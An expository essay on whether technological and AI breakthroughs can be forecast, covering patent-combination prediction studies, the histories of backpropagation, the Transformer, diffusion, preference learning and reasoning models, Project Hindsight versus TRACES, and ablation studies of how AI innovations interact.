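Shi and Evans tested the model on the following year's combinations, mixed with random ones. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a real combination above a random one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.98 for biomedicine, 0.97 for physics and 0.95 for patents, so most research does follow established patterns.

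Random combinations are easy to reject, though, since most would make no sense. It is harder to predict which pairs of patent codes will soon appear together for the first time. Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, attempted this with about 1.3 million European patents. They added some 7,200 patent codes to the vocabulary of a small language model, as if each code were a word, and trained it on the patents' texts. They then measured how similar the contexts of two codes were, and used this to predict which pairs that had never appeared together by the end of 2023 would combine in 2024. The AUC was about 0.94. A language model about 25 times larger, which they also trained on patents but without adding the codes to its vocabulary, reached 0.83 to 0.86.

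Even so, such a model would be of limited use for choosing projects, because new combinations are so rare. Fenoaltea and colleagues counted only the most firmly established new pairs as real, at most 1 in 20,000 and sometimes as few as 1 in 40,000. A model with an AUC of 0.94 might, for instance, catch 80 percent of the real pairs while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the rest. At 1 in 20,000, it would flag about 2,500 pairs for each real one it caught.

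Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026), in *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*, give another reason not to take a high AUC at face value. They studied 201,710 pairs of patent codes from the year each pair first appeared, and used seven facts available in that year to predict the pattern of its later reuse by inventors. Their predictions had an AUC of 0.914, but the calendar year alone gave 0.874. Much of the apparent accuracy came from knowing the period, mainly because the kinds of things people patent changed over time.

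A forecaster may also know what is coming without knowing when. Fenoaltea and colleagues found that pairs of codes that first combined in 2023 already had unusually similar contexts in 2006. But they were looking back at pairs that did combine, whereas a forecaster in 2006 would have had to pick those pairs out from others that looked just as promising and never combined.

*Suspense and Surprise in the Book of Technology* (Kwon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) uses 8.9 million American patents to predict links between 438 broad technology classes, based on how popular the classes were and how similar their contexts were. Of the 63,696 links that inventors had made by 2015, the model had predicted 53,533 at some point. For 9,131 links, it had predicted the connection but stopped doing so before inventors made it. Throughout the period, there were about 20,000 pairs of classes that the model predicted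 would link but that had not yet done so.

### The combinations that matter most

Shi and Evans also asked what became of the combinations their model thought unlikely. Shi and Evans (2019), in *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, an earlier version of the study, define the surprise of a combination as

−log Σ_d θ₁(d) · θ₂(d)

If two keywords each have 90 percent of their weight in the same topic and 10 percent in another, the sum is 0.82 and the surprise, using natural logarithms, is about 0.2. If one keyword's weights are reversed, the sum is 0.18 and the surprise is about 1.7.

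In biomedicine, nearly half of the papers with the most surprising combinations of both keywords and cited journals were among the most cited 10 percent of their year, about five times the rate for a random paper. The most surprising patents were twice as likely as a random patent to be hits. Many of the surprising successes came from researchers who took their methods to a distant field and published there. Work that won Nobel prizes had surprising combinations of keywords but cited a less surprising mixture of journals than average, perhaps because each prize committee rewards its own discipline.

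Forecasters can predict ordinary combinations of technologies well, but these usually change little. The combinations that turn out to matter most are often ones that a forecasting model rates as unlikely. A list of improbable combinations would therefore include more of the breakthroughs than a list of probable ones, but most of its predictions would be wrong.

Kwon and colleagues found nearly the reverse for patents. Links that their model had long expected were more likely than average to be among the top 5 percent for citations within ten years. Surprising links were less likely, and the more surprising the link, the lower its chance. The studies may disagree because Kwon and colleagues sorted patents into 438 classes, while Shi and Evans used 158,073 subclasses, which capture unusual combinations within a class. Kwon and colleagues agree that surprising links occasionally lead to major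 breakthroughs, which fits Fleming's picture of a low average with a wide spread.

*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) measured how badly five language models predicted the abstracts of more than two million papers published just after the models finished training. The papers that the models predicted worst were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most dismissed work. In the humanities, the most predictable papers did best.

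Other researchers doubt that breakthroughs come from unusual combinations. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) cites Kaplan and Vakili's study of 2,384 nanotechnology patents, in which patents that started new topics came more often from searching within one field than from combining distant ones. It also cites a study by Fontana and colleagues of 230,000 physics papers, which found that two common measures of unusual combination identified interdisciplinary work well but had no strong link to papers that won Nobel prizes.

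On balance, the evidence better supports the claim that improbable combinations vary more in their outcomes than the claim that they do better on average. In most of these studies, improbable combinations include more of the extreme successes, but improbability is weak evidence that a given combination will succeed. Researchers have since asked AI systems to judge particular projects, which is harder than ranking pairs of codes.

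### What patents and citations leave out

All this evidence comes from records of finished work. Shi and Evans point out that the papers they studied had all passed peer review, which presumably removed many speculative combinations, and they suspect that novel work does well afterwards partly because it has survived so much scepticism. The fivefold figure must therefore overstate how well surprising ideas do as a whole, including the ones that researchers abandoned or journals rejected, but nobody can say by how much. Patent records have a similar gap, since companies can keep a method secret or never apply.

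A patent's codes describe only what is new about the invention, not everything it uses. The American patent office also limits each patent to one invention. As Youn and colleagues explain, a company can patent the many components of a jet engine but not the engine as a whole. Patent records are therefore better evidence of how inventors make parts than of how companies assemble large systems. A chatbot made of several models, a filter and web access is much more like the engine than its parts. Codes also cannot show a new combination of two things that share a code. Fenoaltea and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that their method deals only with pairs, although many inventions need three or more technologies at once.

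Citations are a rough measure of importance. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* notes that citation habits differ between fields, that social and institutional pressures affect citations, and that citations miss much of what makes work original or useful in practice. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a 2017 study in which novel papers were less likely to be highly cited in the first few years, so counting citations too early undervalues the work that was hardest to predict. Citation counts also don't distinguish an invention that cures a disease from one that makes a weapon cheaper.

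Patent records are weakest on technologies that are themselves new. Examiners create a code for a technology only after someone has invented it, and then apply the code to older patents. Studies of past inventions therefore benefit from categories that did not exist at the time. A model with 7,200 codes can rank every pair of them, but it cannot propose a pair that includes a technology with no code yet.

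## How did the main inventions of modern AI come about?

Patents are a poor guide to AI's main inventions, but the researchers' papers, code and recollections show what they were trying to do. The table outlines five cases. The delay in each case runs from the paper that set out the idea in roughly its modern form to the system that made it widely known.

| Innovation | What its makers wanted | What it led to | Delay | What it was waiting for |
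|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation in layered neural networks (1986) | Networks that learn for themselves what to look for in images and language | AlexNet (2012), then most of today's AI | 26 years | Chips made for games, and a huge set of labelled pictures |
| Diffusion models (2015) | A statistical model both flexible and easy to calculate with | Image generators (2022) | 7 years | Better networks, and a link between words and pictures |
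| The Transformer (2017) | Better and faster translation | ChatGPT (2022) | 5 years | Pretraining on enormous amounts of ordinary text |
| Learning from human preferences (2017) | A way to teach goals that are hard to write down | ChatGPT (2022) | 5 years | Language models that could already write |
| Chain-of-thought prompting (2022) | Better answers from existing models | Reasoning models (2024) | Under 3 years | Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers |

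### Neural networks and chips made for games

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, introduced a neural network that recognised images such as letters. It had one layer of adjustable weights, which limited what it could learn. Networks with more layers seemed likely to do better, but nobody had a good way to train them, and by the early 1970s most AI researchers had given up on neural networks.

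Backpropagation solved the training problem. The program compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards from the output layer to the input layer, adjusting the weights in each layer to reduce the difference. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published two papers on it in 1986. They belonged to a group of cognitive scientists in San Diego, outside the AI community. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) lists earlier inventions of the method in 1963 and 1976.

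For more than two decades after 1986, neural networks could not consistently beat other methods. Hooker mainly blames the computers of the time. Ordinary processors carry out instructions one after another and must keep fetching numbers from memory, which makes them slow at multiplying the large tables of numbers that make up neural networks. She says neural networks lost a "hardware lottery", in which ideas win because they suit the available chips and software, not because they are better than their rivals.

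In the early 1980s, a series of essays on associative memory argued that neural networks would need massive parallelism, meaning many calculations at once. Companies and laboratories then tried to build massively parallel machines. But many of their designs suited the logic programs that most AI researchers were writing, and the chips made for neural networks were too expensive to keep improving without a mass market.

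Video games provided that market. A graphics processing unit (GPU) draws a scene by doing the same simple arithmetic on many points at once, and the multiplications in a neural network have the same form. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, which made it easier to program its GPUs for other purposes. Hooker notes that Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in 2012, and that a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

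In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a Computer History Museum history, Hsu (2025) credits data as much as chips. In 2006, against conventional wisdom, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began collecting pictures to illustrate every noun in English and paid online workers to label them. The resulting collection, ImageNet, was several orders of magnitude larger than any before it. Li started an annual contest in 2010, but in its first two years even the best programs made only marginal improvements.

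Ilya Sutskever, a graduate student of Hinton's in Toronto, believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data. In 2011 he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written CUDA code to train networks on a much smaller set of pictures. He adapted it to run on two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent a year adjusting and retraining the network, called AlexNet, until it beat its competitors. When he presented it at a conference in October 2012, veteran researchers were unconvinced. Within a few years, the share of leading computer vision papers that used neural networks went from almost none to almost all.

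Two earlier results suggest that chips and data were complements. DanNet, a neural network that Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained on GPUs, won four image-recognition contests in 2011 but did not change the field, because the data sets were small. Methods other than neural networks had made only marginal gains on ImageNet. Someone who judged either chips or data by its results without the other would therefore have underrated it. These comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment, since the teams also differed in skill and in the details of their networks.

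Hinton has since given four reasons why backpropagation disappointed in the 1980s: the labelled data sets were far too small, the computers were far too slow, researchers chose poor starting values for the weights, and they used the wrong kind of unit. Fixing the last two did not require new chips. OpenAI similarly notes that deep learning, the field of many-layered neural networks, has a long history of people missing simple insights for years.

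### The Transformer, built for translation

In 2017 the best translation programs used recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017) illustrates a drawback of this with the word "bank" in a sentence that ends with either "road" or "river". A recurrent network can determine the meaning of "bank" only after processing every word in between, and the more steps a decision takes, the harder it is to learn. Reading in order also makes poor use of GPUs, which can do many calculations at once.

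Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks to connect distant words. Jakob Uszkoreit, a Google engineer, proposed dropping the recurrent part and keeping the attention. He and seven colleagues published the result in *Attention Is All You Need*.

In the Transformer, each word gets three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update the word "bank", the network multiplies its query with the key of every word in the sentence, which gives each word a score. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols,

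Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of all the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of each key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. If "river" scores 2 and the only other word scores 0, "river" gets a weight of about 0.88.

The network can do this for all the words at once. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues also compare how much calculation each design needs. For a sentence of *n* words, each represented by a list of *d* numbers, a recurrent layer needs roughly n·d² operations and an attention layer n²·d. With their *d* of 512, attention takes about a tenth as much calculation as recurrence for a 50-word sentence, but about ten times as much for a 5,000-word document. Attention was therefore a promising design for translating sentences, but less obviously so for reading books.

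Most of the Transformer's other parts came from earlier work, including the method of adjusting weights, the shortcuts that carry information past each layer and the way of splitting rare words into pieces. Vaswani and colleagues chose a form of attention that could use highly optimised code for multiplying tables of numbers. They designed the Transformer to suit the hardware, which partly explains why it won the hardware lottery.

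"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the Transformer, a neural network intended to beat the best translation systems. It did so with a fraction of the training computation. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its inventors, reported that with little adaptation the network also analysed grammar better than all but one of the specialised systems, and that the team had begun to try it on images and video.

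The translation model learned from pairs of sentences translated by people, 4.5 million of them for English and German. In 2018 OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, trained a Transformer to predict the next word in several thousand unpublished books, a task that needed no translations or labels. It then adapted the model to other tasks with a little extra training. This method could use almost any text, and OpenAI scaled it up through GPT-2 and GPT-3 to the model behind ChatGPT.

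Someone who foresaw the Transformer's importance in 2017 might still have expected Google, not OpenAI, to release the first famous chatbot. Several former Google scientists and engineers blame Google's failure to do so on the layers of management that had to approve ideas, according to Advisor Perspectives' *AI Superstars That Google Lost* (2023). In 2023, Google had about 7,100 people working on AI, while OpenAI had about 150 AI researchers. By the end of that year, all eight inventors of the Transformer had left Google.

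### From the physics of diffusion to image generators

Statistical models that are simple enough to calculate with usually fit real data badly, and those flexible enough to fit it are usually too hard to calculate with. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley wanted to solve this old problem. Their 2015 paper, *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, borrowed the idea of diffusion from physics, the process by which a drop of ink spreads through water and gradually loses its shape.

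Their method adds a little random noise to a picture, then a little more, until only noise remains. One step is

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

where *xₜ* is the picture after *t* steps, *ε* is fresh random noise and *βₜ* is a small number that sets how much noise to add. If every step is small enough, the reverse step has the same simple mathematical form, and a neural network can learn to undo the noise one step at a time. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and runs the network backwards through all the steps.

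The 2015 model produced handwritten digits, textures and tiny photographs. Most researchers preferred a rival method from 2014, the generative adversarial network, because its pictures were sharper. In that method, one network makes pictures and another tries to spot the fakes.

In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley made diffusion a competitive way to generate images. They added noise to pictures over 1,000 steps, until less than 1 percent of the original picture's strength remained, and trained a network to predict the noise. They used a type of network that other researchers had developed for medical images in 2015. Training on small photographs took about half a day on eight specialised chips. This is little enough compute to suggest that a lack of attention held diffusion back at least as much as a lack of compute.

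An image generator also has to match its pictures to the user's request. In 2021 OpenAI trained a system called CLIP on 400 million pictures and their captions to score how well a picture matched a description. OpenAI combined CLIP with diffusion in DALL-E 2, which it announced in April 2022. Stable Diffusion, released that August, used part of CLIP to process the user's request and ran the diffusion on compressed pictures, so that people could make images on a home computer with a good graphics card.

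Anyone predicting these generators from the 2015 paper would have had to foresee a network for medical images, a simpler training target and a system for matching pictures with captions, all developed by teams working on different problems.

### Learning from human preferences

ChatGPT depends on two papers that went online on 12 June 2017. One is the Transformer paper, and the other is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.

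Reinforcement learning needs a score to maximise, and many goals are hard to write down as a score. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of an AI system playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. They trained a second network, now called a reward model, to predict the answers. If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of *R₁* and *R₂*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

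P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the reward model scores one clip a point higher than another, it predicts a 73 percent chance that a person will prefer the higher-scored clip. The AI system then trained to maximise the reward model's score. It is hard to write a score for backflips by hand, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do them from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

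Christiano and colleagues wanted people to be able to tell AI systems what they want with less human effort, partly for the sake of safety, and were not trying to build a chatbot. Within two years OpenAI was using their method on language models, at first to adjust the style of their writing and to improve summaries. This required models that could already write intelligibly, because a model learns very little from people's choices between two pieces of gibberish.

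By 2022 the models wrote well but often failed to do what users asked. OpenAI trained a version called InstructGPT on human preferences, and people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was trained in nearly the same way and had a chat window. OpenAI called it a research preview, and its popularity surprised the people who had built it.

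### From written steps to reasoning models

Chain-of-thought prompting required no further training of the model. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked examples with written-out intermediate steps before a question. This raised the accuracy of Google's largest language model on a set of school mathematics problems from about 18 percent to about 57 percent.

Smaller models did no better with this, or did worse, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. A researcher who had tried it on the models of 2019 would have had good reason to drop it.

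GPT-4 was good at written reasoning, which led OpenAI to train for it deliberately, using reinforcement learning. The company's first reasoning model, o1, appeared in September 2024. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on average, while GPT-4o, an earlier model, solved 12 percent.

OpenAI published few details, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a working method along with its own model, DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, DeepSeek took a model straight from pretraining and rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Its score on the same exam rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent, and it began to write longer solutions and check its own work without being shown examples. Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced a similar model on the same day. These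 were not fully independent inventions, since o1 had already shown that reasoning models were possible.

The delay here was short, perhaps because a few well-funded companies had all the parts and were looking for this kind of improvement. A forecaster in early 2022 could have thought of combining chain-of-thought prompting with reinforcement learning, and some researchers proposed related ideas that year. The size of the gain was much harder to foresee.

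### What some people foresaw

Several people in these histories foresaw that an ingredient would matter but could not describe the invention that would use it. The essays of the early 1980s called for parallel machines, Li thought that computer vision needed far more pictures, and Sutskever expected neural networks to improve with more data.

Scaling is the clearest success of this kind. In 2017 researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed that the errors of neural networks fell along smooth curves as training data grew. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models, which implied that a much larger model would predict text much better. A few months later OpenAI built GPT-3, with over a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, and its loss fell roughly as the scaling laws implied. Many other researchers doubted that size alone would bring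 anything interesting. Those who bet on scaling were right that the loss would fall and that some useful abilities would follow.

Most of these were minority opinions. In 2010, computer-vision experts would probably have said little about neural networks if asked which approach would win. But listening to confident minorities instead would not have been reliable, because many minorities are wrong and few people write histories of the ones that are.

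### Bets that disappointed

Well-funded majorities have also been wrong. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI research followed the symbolic approach, in which programmers write facts and rules for a computer to reason with. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build powerful computers for this kind of reasoning. The machines suited logic programming, and little of today's AI descends from them. In the United States, the company Thinking Machines sold a computer with many processors working in parallel, and went bankrupt after its initial funding from the Pentagon's research agency ended.

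Even researchers with a good record can misjudge which ideas will succeed. In 2017 Hinton, whose faith in neural networks had proved right after decades, introduced capsule networks with two colleagues. They hoped the networks would represent how the parts of an object fit together and recognise it from any angle. Capsule networks attracted much attention but have not replaced competing designs.

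Hooker offers capsule networks as a modern example of a lost hardware lottery. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their unusual operations are very slow on GPUs and on Google's neural network chips. Her explanation may be right, but supporters of almost any failed idea can say that the chips did not suit it. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. To find out, someone would have to design such hardware, which by her figures costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years.

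Other projects fail because they come too early. In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, software that let AI systems practise on games and websites using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Systems that started with no knowledge of language or the world learned very slowly, and OpenAI soon abandoned the project. Years later, when developers could start from a pretrained language model, AI agents that use websites became ordinary products. A fair reviewer in 2017 would have called Universe a failure, and no evidence available then could have shown whether the idea was wrong or just too early.

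The hardware lottery continues because chipmakers want a design to stay useful for at least three years, so they optimise for models that already sell. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for Transformers could sideline text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, even if text diffusion would be better in the long run. But researchers can also influence chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, partly to create a market for it.

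Slow chip development helps forecasters. The chips that researchers will use in two years are already being designed, so it is easier to predict which kinds of idea will take little compute to try than to predict the ideas themselves.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

All five histories start from a success and work backwards. In the 1960s two American agencies used this approach to find out what kind of research leads to inventions, and reached opposite conclusions.

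The Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending paid off. For Project Hindsight, teams of military scientists and engineers studied 20 recent weapon systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a cargo aircraft and a night-vision device. They compared them with earlier equipment that did roughly the same job, looked for every new piece of science or technology, and traced each one back to the people who first thought of it and tested it. They called each of these contributions an event and documented 710.

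According to the final report of *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), 91 percent of the events were technology and 9 percent were science. The teams found very little evidence that recent research without a practical goal had improved the weapons. In over 85 percent of the technological events, someone who needed a solution had defined the problem first. In a 1967 *Science* article, also titled *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson wrote that the improvements came mostly from the combined effect of many innovations, only 10 percent of which had existed when engineers designed the earlier equipment.

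An interim report in 1966 alarmed supporters of basic research. Partly in response, the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. It examined five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (a material for computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for studying unstable molecules). All five originated in research that had no application in view, and such research made up about 70 percent of the events in the study.

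The most obvious difference between the studies is that Hindsight counted only events after 1945, a span of about twenty years, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. TRACES begins its history of magnetic ferrites, for example, with crystal chemistry in 1895.

The figures in TRACES can be used to estimate how much the time window matters. Twenty years before an innovation, 70 percent of the research without a practical goal had already happened, but only 38 percent of the research with one. Suppose a study traces 100 events, 70 without a practical goal and 30 with one. A twenty-year window would keep 21 of the 70 and about 19 of the 30, so the share without a practical goal would fall from 70 percent to about 53 percent. Even if all 30 events with a practical goal fell inside the window, the share would be about 41 percent. Both figures are far above what Hindsight found, so the window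 explains only part of the disagreement.

The rest probably comes from what the two studies counted and how. Hindsight examined improvements to existing weapons, while TRACES chose new inventions. Their categories also differed, and each TRACES team classified its own events. Both agencies had an interest in the answer. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, takes the Pentagon's side, calling its study objective and the Foundation's work "very unscientific". That seems too generous to Hindsight, which also gave every event the same weight, so an event behind the transistor counted the same as one behind a better missile launcher.

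The Hindsight report concedes much of this. Its director, Raymond Isenson, wrote that research without a practical goal can take twenty years or more to be used in a weapon, and that its value over fifty years had been immense. He noted that if the teams had counted each use of Newton's laws or Ohm's law, the total would have far exceeded all the recent events they did count. Kash, in *The Sources of Commercial Technological Innovation*, concludes from the wider debate that research is central to some technologies, such as pharmaceuticals, and marginal to others, and that its contribution is generally very hard to prove.

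Histories of AI also depend on how far back they start. Tracing ChatGPT back five years leads to engineers at large companies who were trying to improve translation and control AI systems, while tracing it back forty years leads to cognitive scientists studying how minds might learn. Both accounts are accurate, but they suggest different research for a government to fund.

### The ideas nobody traces

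These studies also examined only successes, a problem that a longer window would not fix. Isenson admitted that Hindsight had no control group, and explained that failures are extremely hard to define. The Navaho missile, for instance, never entered service but was one of the richest sources of technology for other weapons.

The same weakness affects the pattern in histories of AI, in which an idea succeeds once a missing complement arrives. Suppose 1,000 research ideas look promising but work badly, and ten of them eventually become important. A historian who studies those ten may find that every one had lacked something, such as faster chips or more data. But perhaps 900 of the other 990 also lacked something that never came, or that came and didn't help. Knowing that an idea lacks a complement would then raise its chance of success only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, so the pattern would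 be almost useless for picking the next success even though it holds for all ten past ones.

A better test uses judgements that people recorded before they knew the result, and Hindsight contains a few. The Department of Defense began developing at least three systems, the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo aircraft, after being assured that the necessary science and technology already existed. The dates of the events show that those assurances were wrong. About 41 percent of the events behind Lance happened after its development had begun. Isenson's explanation was that engineers judge a new system by extrapolating from their experience, and must extrapolate further the more advanced the system is.

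The researchers' own colleagues did not do much better. When the teams studied important scientific contributions from people who were not recognised experts, they found that the researchers' peers had often known about the work and disagreed about its merit. The successful researchers had left the group and found money elsewhere. Isenson concluded that every field should have several independent sources of funding, because in at least four cases a strict test of cost-effectiveness would probably have stopped an idea that later became the dominant technology. This evidence comes from ideas that survived, so it does not show how often sceptical colleagues were right.

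## What happens when separate AI innovations are put together?

The history of AlexNet is only weak evidence that chips and data were complements. AI researchers can test interactions more directly by training the same system with and without an innovation and comparing the results. They have done this for game-playing programs and, mostly at small scale, for language models.

### Measuring gains and interactions

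A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old method's performance. If a model reaches a certain loss after 10^18 FLOP with the old method and after 5 × 10^17 with the new one, the gain is 2. The measure puts very different innovations, such as a better network and better training text, on the same scale.

If two innovations didn't affect each other, their gains would multiply. Two that each halve the compute would together cut it to a quarter. An interaction measure therefore compares the joint gain with the product of the separate ones:

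I = G_AB / (G_A · G_B)

*G_A* and *G_B* are the gains from adding each innovation alone to the old system, and *G_AB* is the gain from adding both. The innovations are independent if *I* is 1, complements if it is above 1 and substitutes if it is below 1.

Researchers more often do ablations, removing one innovation at a time from the finished system. This can reverse the result. Suppose that A and B each double efficiency alone and together make the system six times as efficient. Then *I* is 6/4, or 1.5, so they are complements. But removing either one from the finished system cuts its efficiency from 6 to 2, a factor of 3. The product of the two ablations is 9, but the actual joint gain is only 6, a ratio of 0.67. Each ablation includes the benefit of having A and B together, so multiplying them counts that benefit twice. With two innovations, the ratio from removing them is always the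 reciprocal of the ratio from adding them, so a joint gain below the product of the ablations is a sign of complements.

### Six improvements to a game-playing program

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. It used a neural network to estimate how many points each possible action would eventually bring. Researchers soon found ways to improve it. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil et al., 2017) combined six of these improvements in one program and then tested the program with each one removed in turn.

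The scores in the table are medians over 57 games, where 0 percent means random play and 100 percent means the average score of a human expert. DQN scored 79 percent, and Rainbow, the full combination, scored 223 percent.

| Improvement | What it changes | Score without the other five | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | Chooses an action with one network and judges it with another, to avoid overestimates | 117% | Little |
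| Prioritised replay | Practises more on past moves whose results it predicted badly | 140% (with double Q-learning) | Large drop |
| Dueling networks | Estimates the value of a situation separately from the value of each action | 151% (with double Q-learning) | Little |
| Multi-step learning | Learns from the rewards of several moves at a time | Not reported | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | Predicts the spread of possible scores, not just the average | 164% | Drop late in training |
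| Noisy networks | Explores by adding adjustable noise inside the network | 118% | Moderate drop |

Rainbow matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames of play, about 1/29 of the 200 million frames in a full training run.

Hessel and colleagues call the improvements "largely complementary", meaning that combining them is worthwhile. They are not complements in the stricter sense, in which the combined gain would exceed the sum of the separate gains. Rainbow's median score was 144 points higher than DQN's, while the separate gains from just five of the six improvements add up to 219 points. That total counts prioritised replay and dueling networks only for what they added to double Q-learning. Medians from different programs don't add up exactly, but the shortfall is large.

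One innovation can make another redundant. Double Q-learning, which is meant to stop the program from overestimating future scores, raised DQN's score from 79 to 117 percent, yet removing it from Rainbow made little difference. Rainbow's version of distributional learning only allows estimates between −10 and +10, and the true values were often higher, so Rainbow underestimated scores even without double Q-learning. Hessel and colleagues suspect that this limit had already corrected the overestimation, and that double Q-learning might matter again if someone widened the range.

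A forecaster with only the six original papers could not have known this. Hessel and colleagues did not measure every interaction either. Six improvements make 64 possible programs, including plain DQN. Training one program on one game took about ten days on one GPU, so testing all 64 on 57 games would have taken about 100 years of GPU time. Smaller tests take less computing time, but according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, later work on smaller benchmarks found different interactions between Rainbow's components.

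### Improvements that don't carry over

Researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer, usually with evidence that their change helps. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google, 2021) tested more than 40 of these changes in the same codebase with the same training settings. The models had about 223 million weights, and the tasks included summarising, answering questions and translating.

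Most of the changes did not help. Those that did tended to be small, such as a different formula inside each unit, or to make the model larger or slower. Several of the other helpful changes had been invented in the same code that the team was using, which suggests that an innovation's gain depends on many details of the surrounding system that people don't think of as innovations.

Narang and colleagues considered other explanations, including programming mistakes. They contacted the inventors of 12 of the techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was right. To test whether the changes needed their own settings, they tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat their first attempt, and the best lowered the design's loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. They argue that a useful improvement should work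 without special tuning. That standard makes sense for someone choosing a method today, but a forecaster also wants to know how well an idea could work once somebody finds the right settings.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the exercise in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), testing 19 newer changes in models of 1.2 billion weights. They trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points to see how much scores vary by chance. Six changes appeared to help. But if 19 useless changes each have a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one will pass. After the team corrected for this, only two gains remained clear. In models of 3 billion weights, training with one of those two changes broke down in all three attempts.

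Small tests were still informative, since all seven promising changes that the team trained successfully at the larger size beat the unmodified model there too. But their order changed, and a combination that ranked seventh at the smaller size came first at the larger one. Some changes may also be substitutes. Two changes to attention raised average accuracy by about 0.5 and 0.4 percentage points separately, but by only 0.2 points together. This is weak evidence, because chance alone moves the score by about 0.2 points.

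The apparent effect of a change also depends on how it is measured. Zhao and colleagues found that replacing the softmax function in attention with a simpler one raised a model's loss by only 2.4 percent but cut its average accuracy on 12 tests by 16 percentage points. Compute-equivalent gains are usually calculated from loss, so they can make a harmful change look nearly harmless.

### A modern car with an old engine

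Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The figures here are from the revised version of their paper.

The first ablations used a small Transformer with 3.6 million weights. Normalisation rescales numbers inside the network to keep training stable, and moving it earlier in each layer gave a gain of 1.87. A newer way of encoding each word's position in the text gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Changing the schedule that sets the size of each training step made less than 5 percent difference. Most of the changes tested gave gains below 2.

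Gundlach and colleagues then reversed four of the changes at once to produce a "Retro Transformer", close to the 2017 original. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer. It was only 1.33 times as efficient, or 0.37 of the predicted figure.

They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a kind of recurrent network. The predicted gain was 21.7 and the actual gain was 7.9, a ratio of 0.36. The prediction multiplies the same 3.55 by the measured gain from switching from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. Nearly all of its error therefore comes from the first comparison, so this result isn't separate evidence for the shortfall.

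To explain the shortfall, Gundlach and colleagues imagine putting the engine of a Ford Model T, introduced in 1908, into a modern car. The engine might run far worse there than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who replaced each modern part in turn with its Model T counterpart would then overestimate how much each part had contributed to progress.

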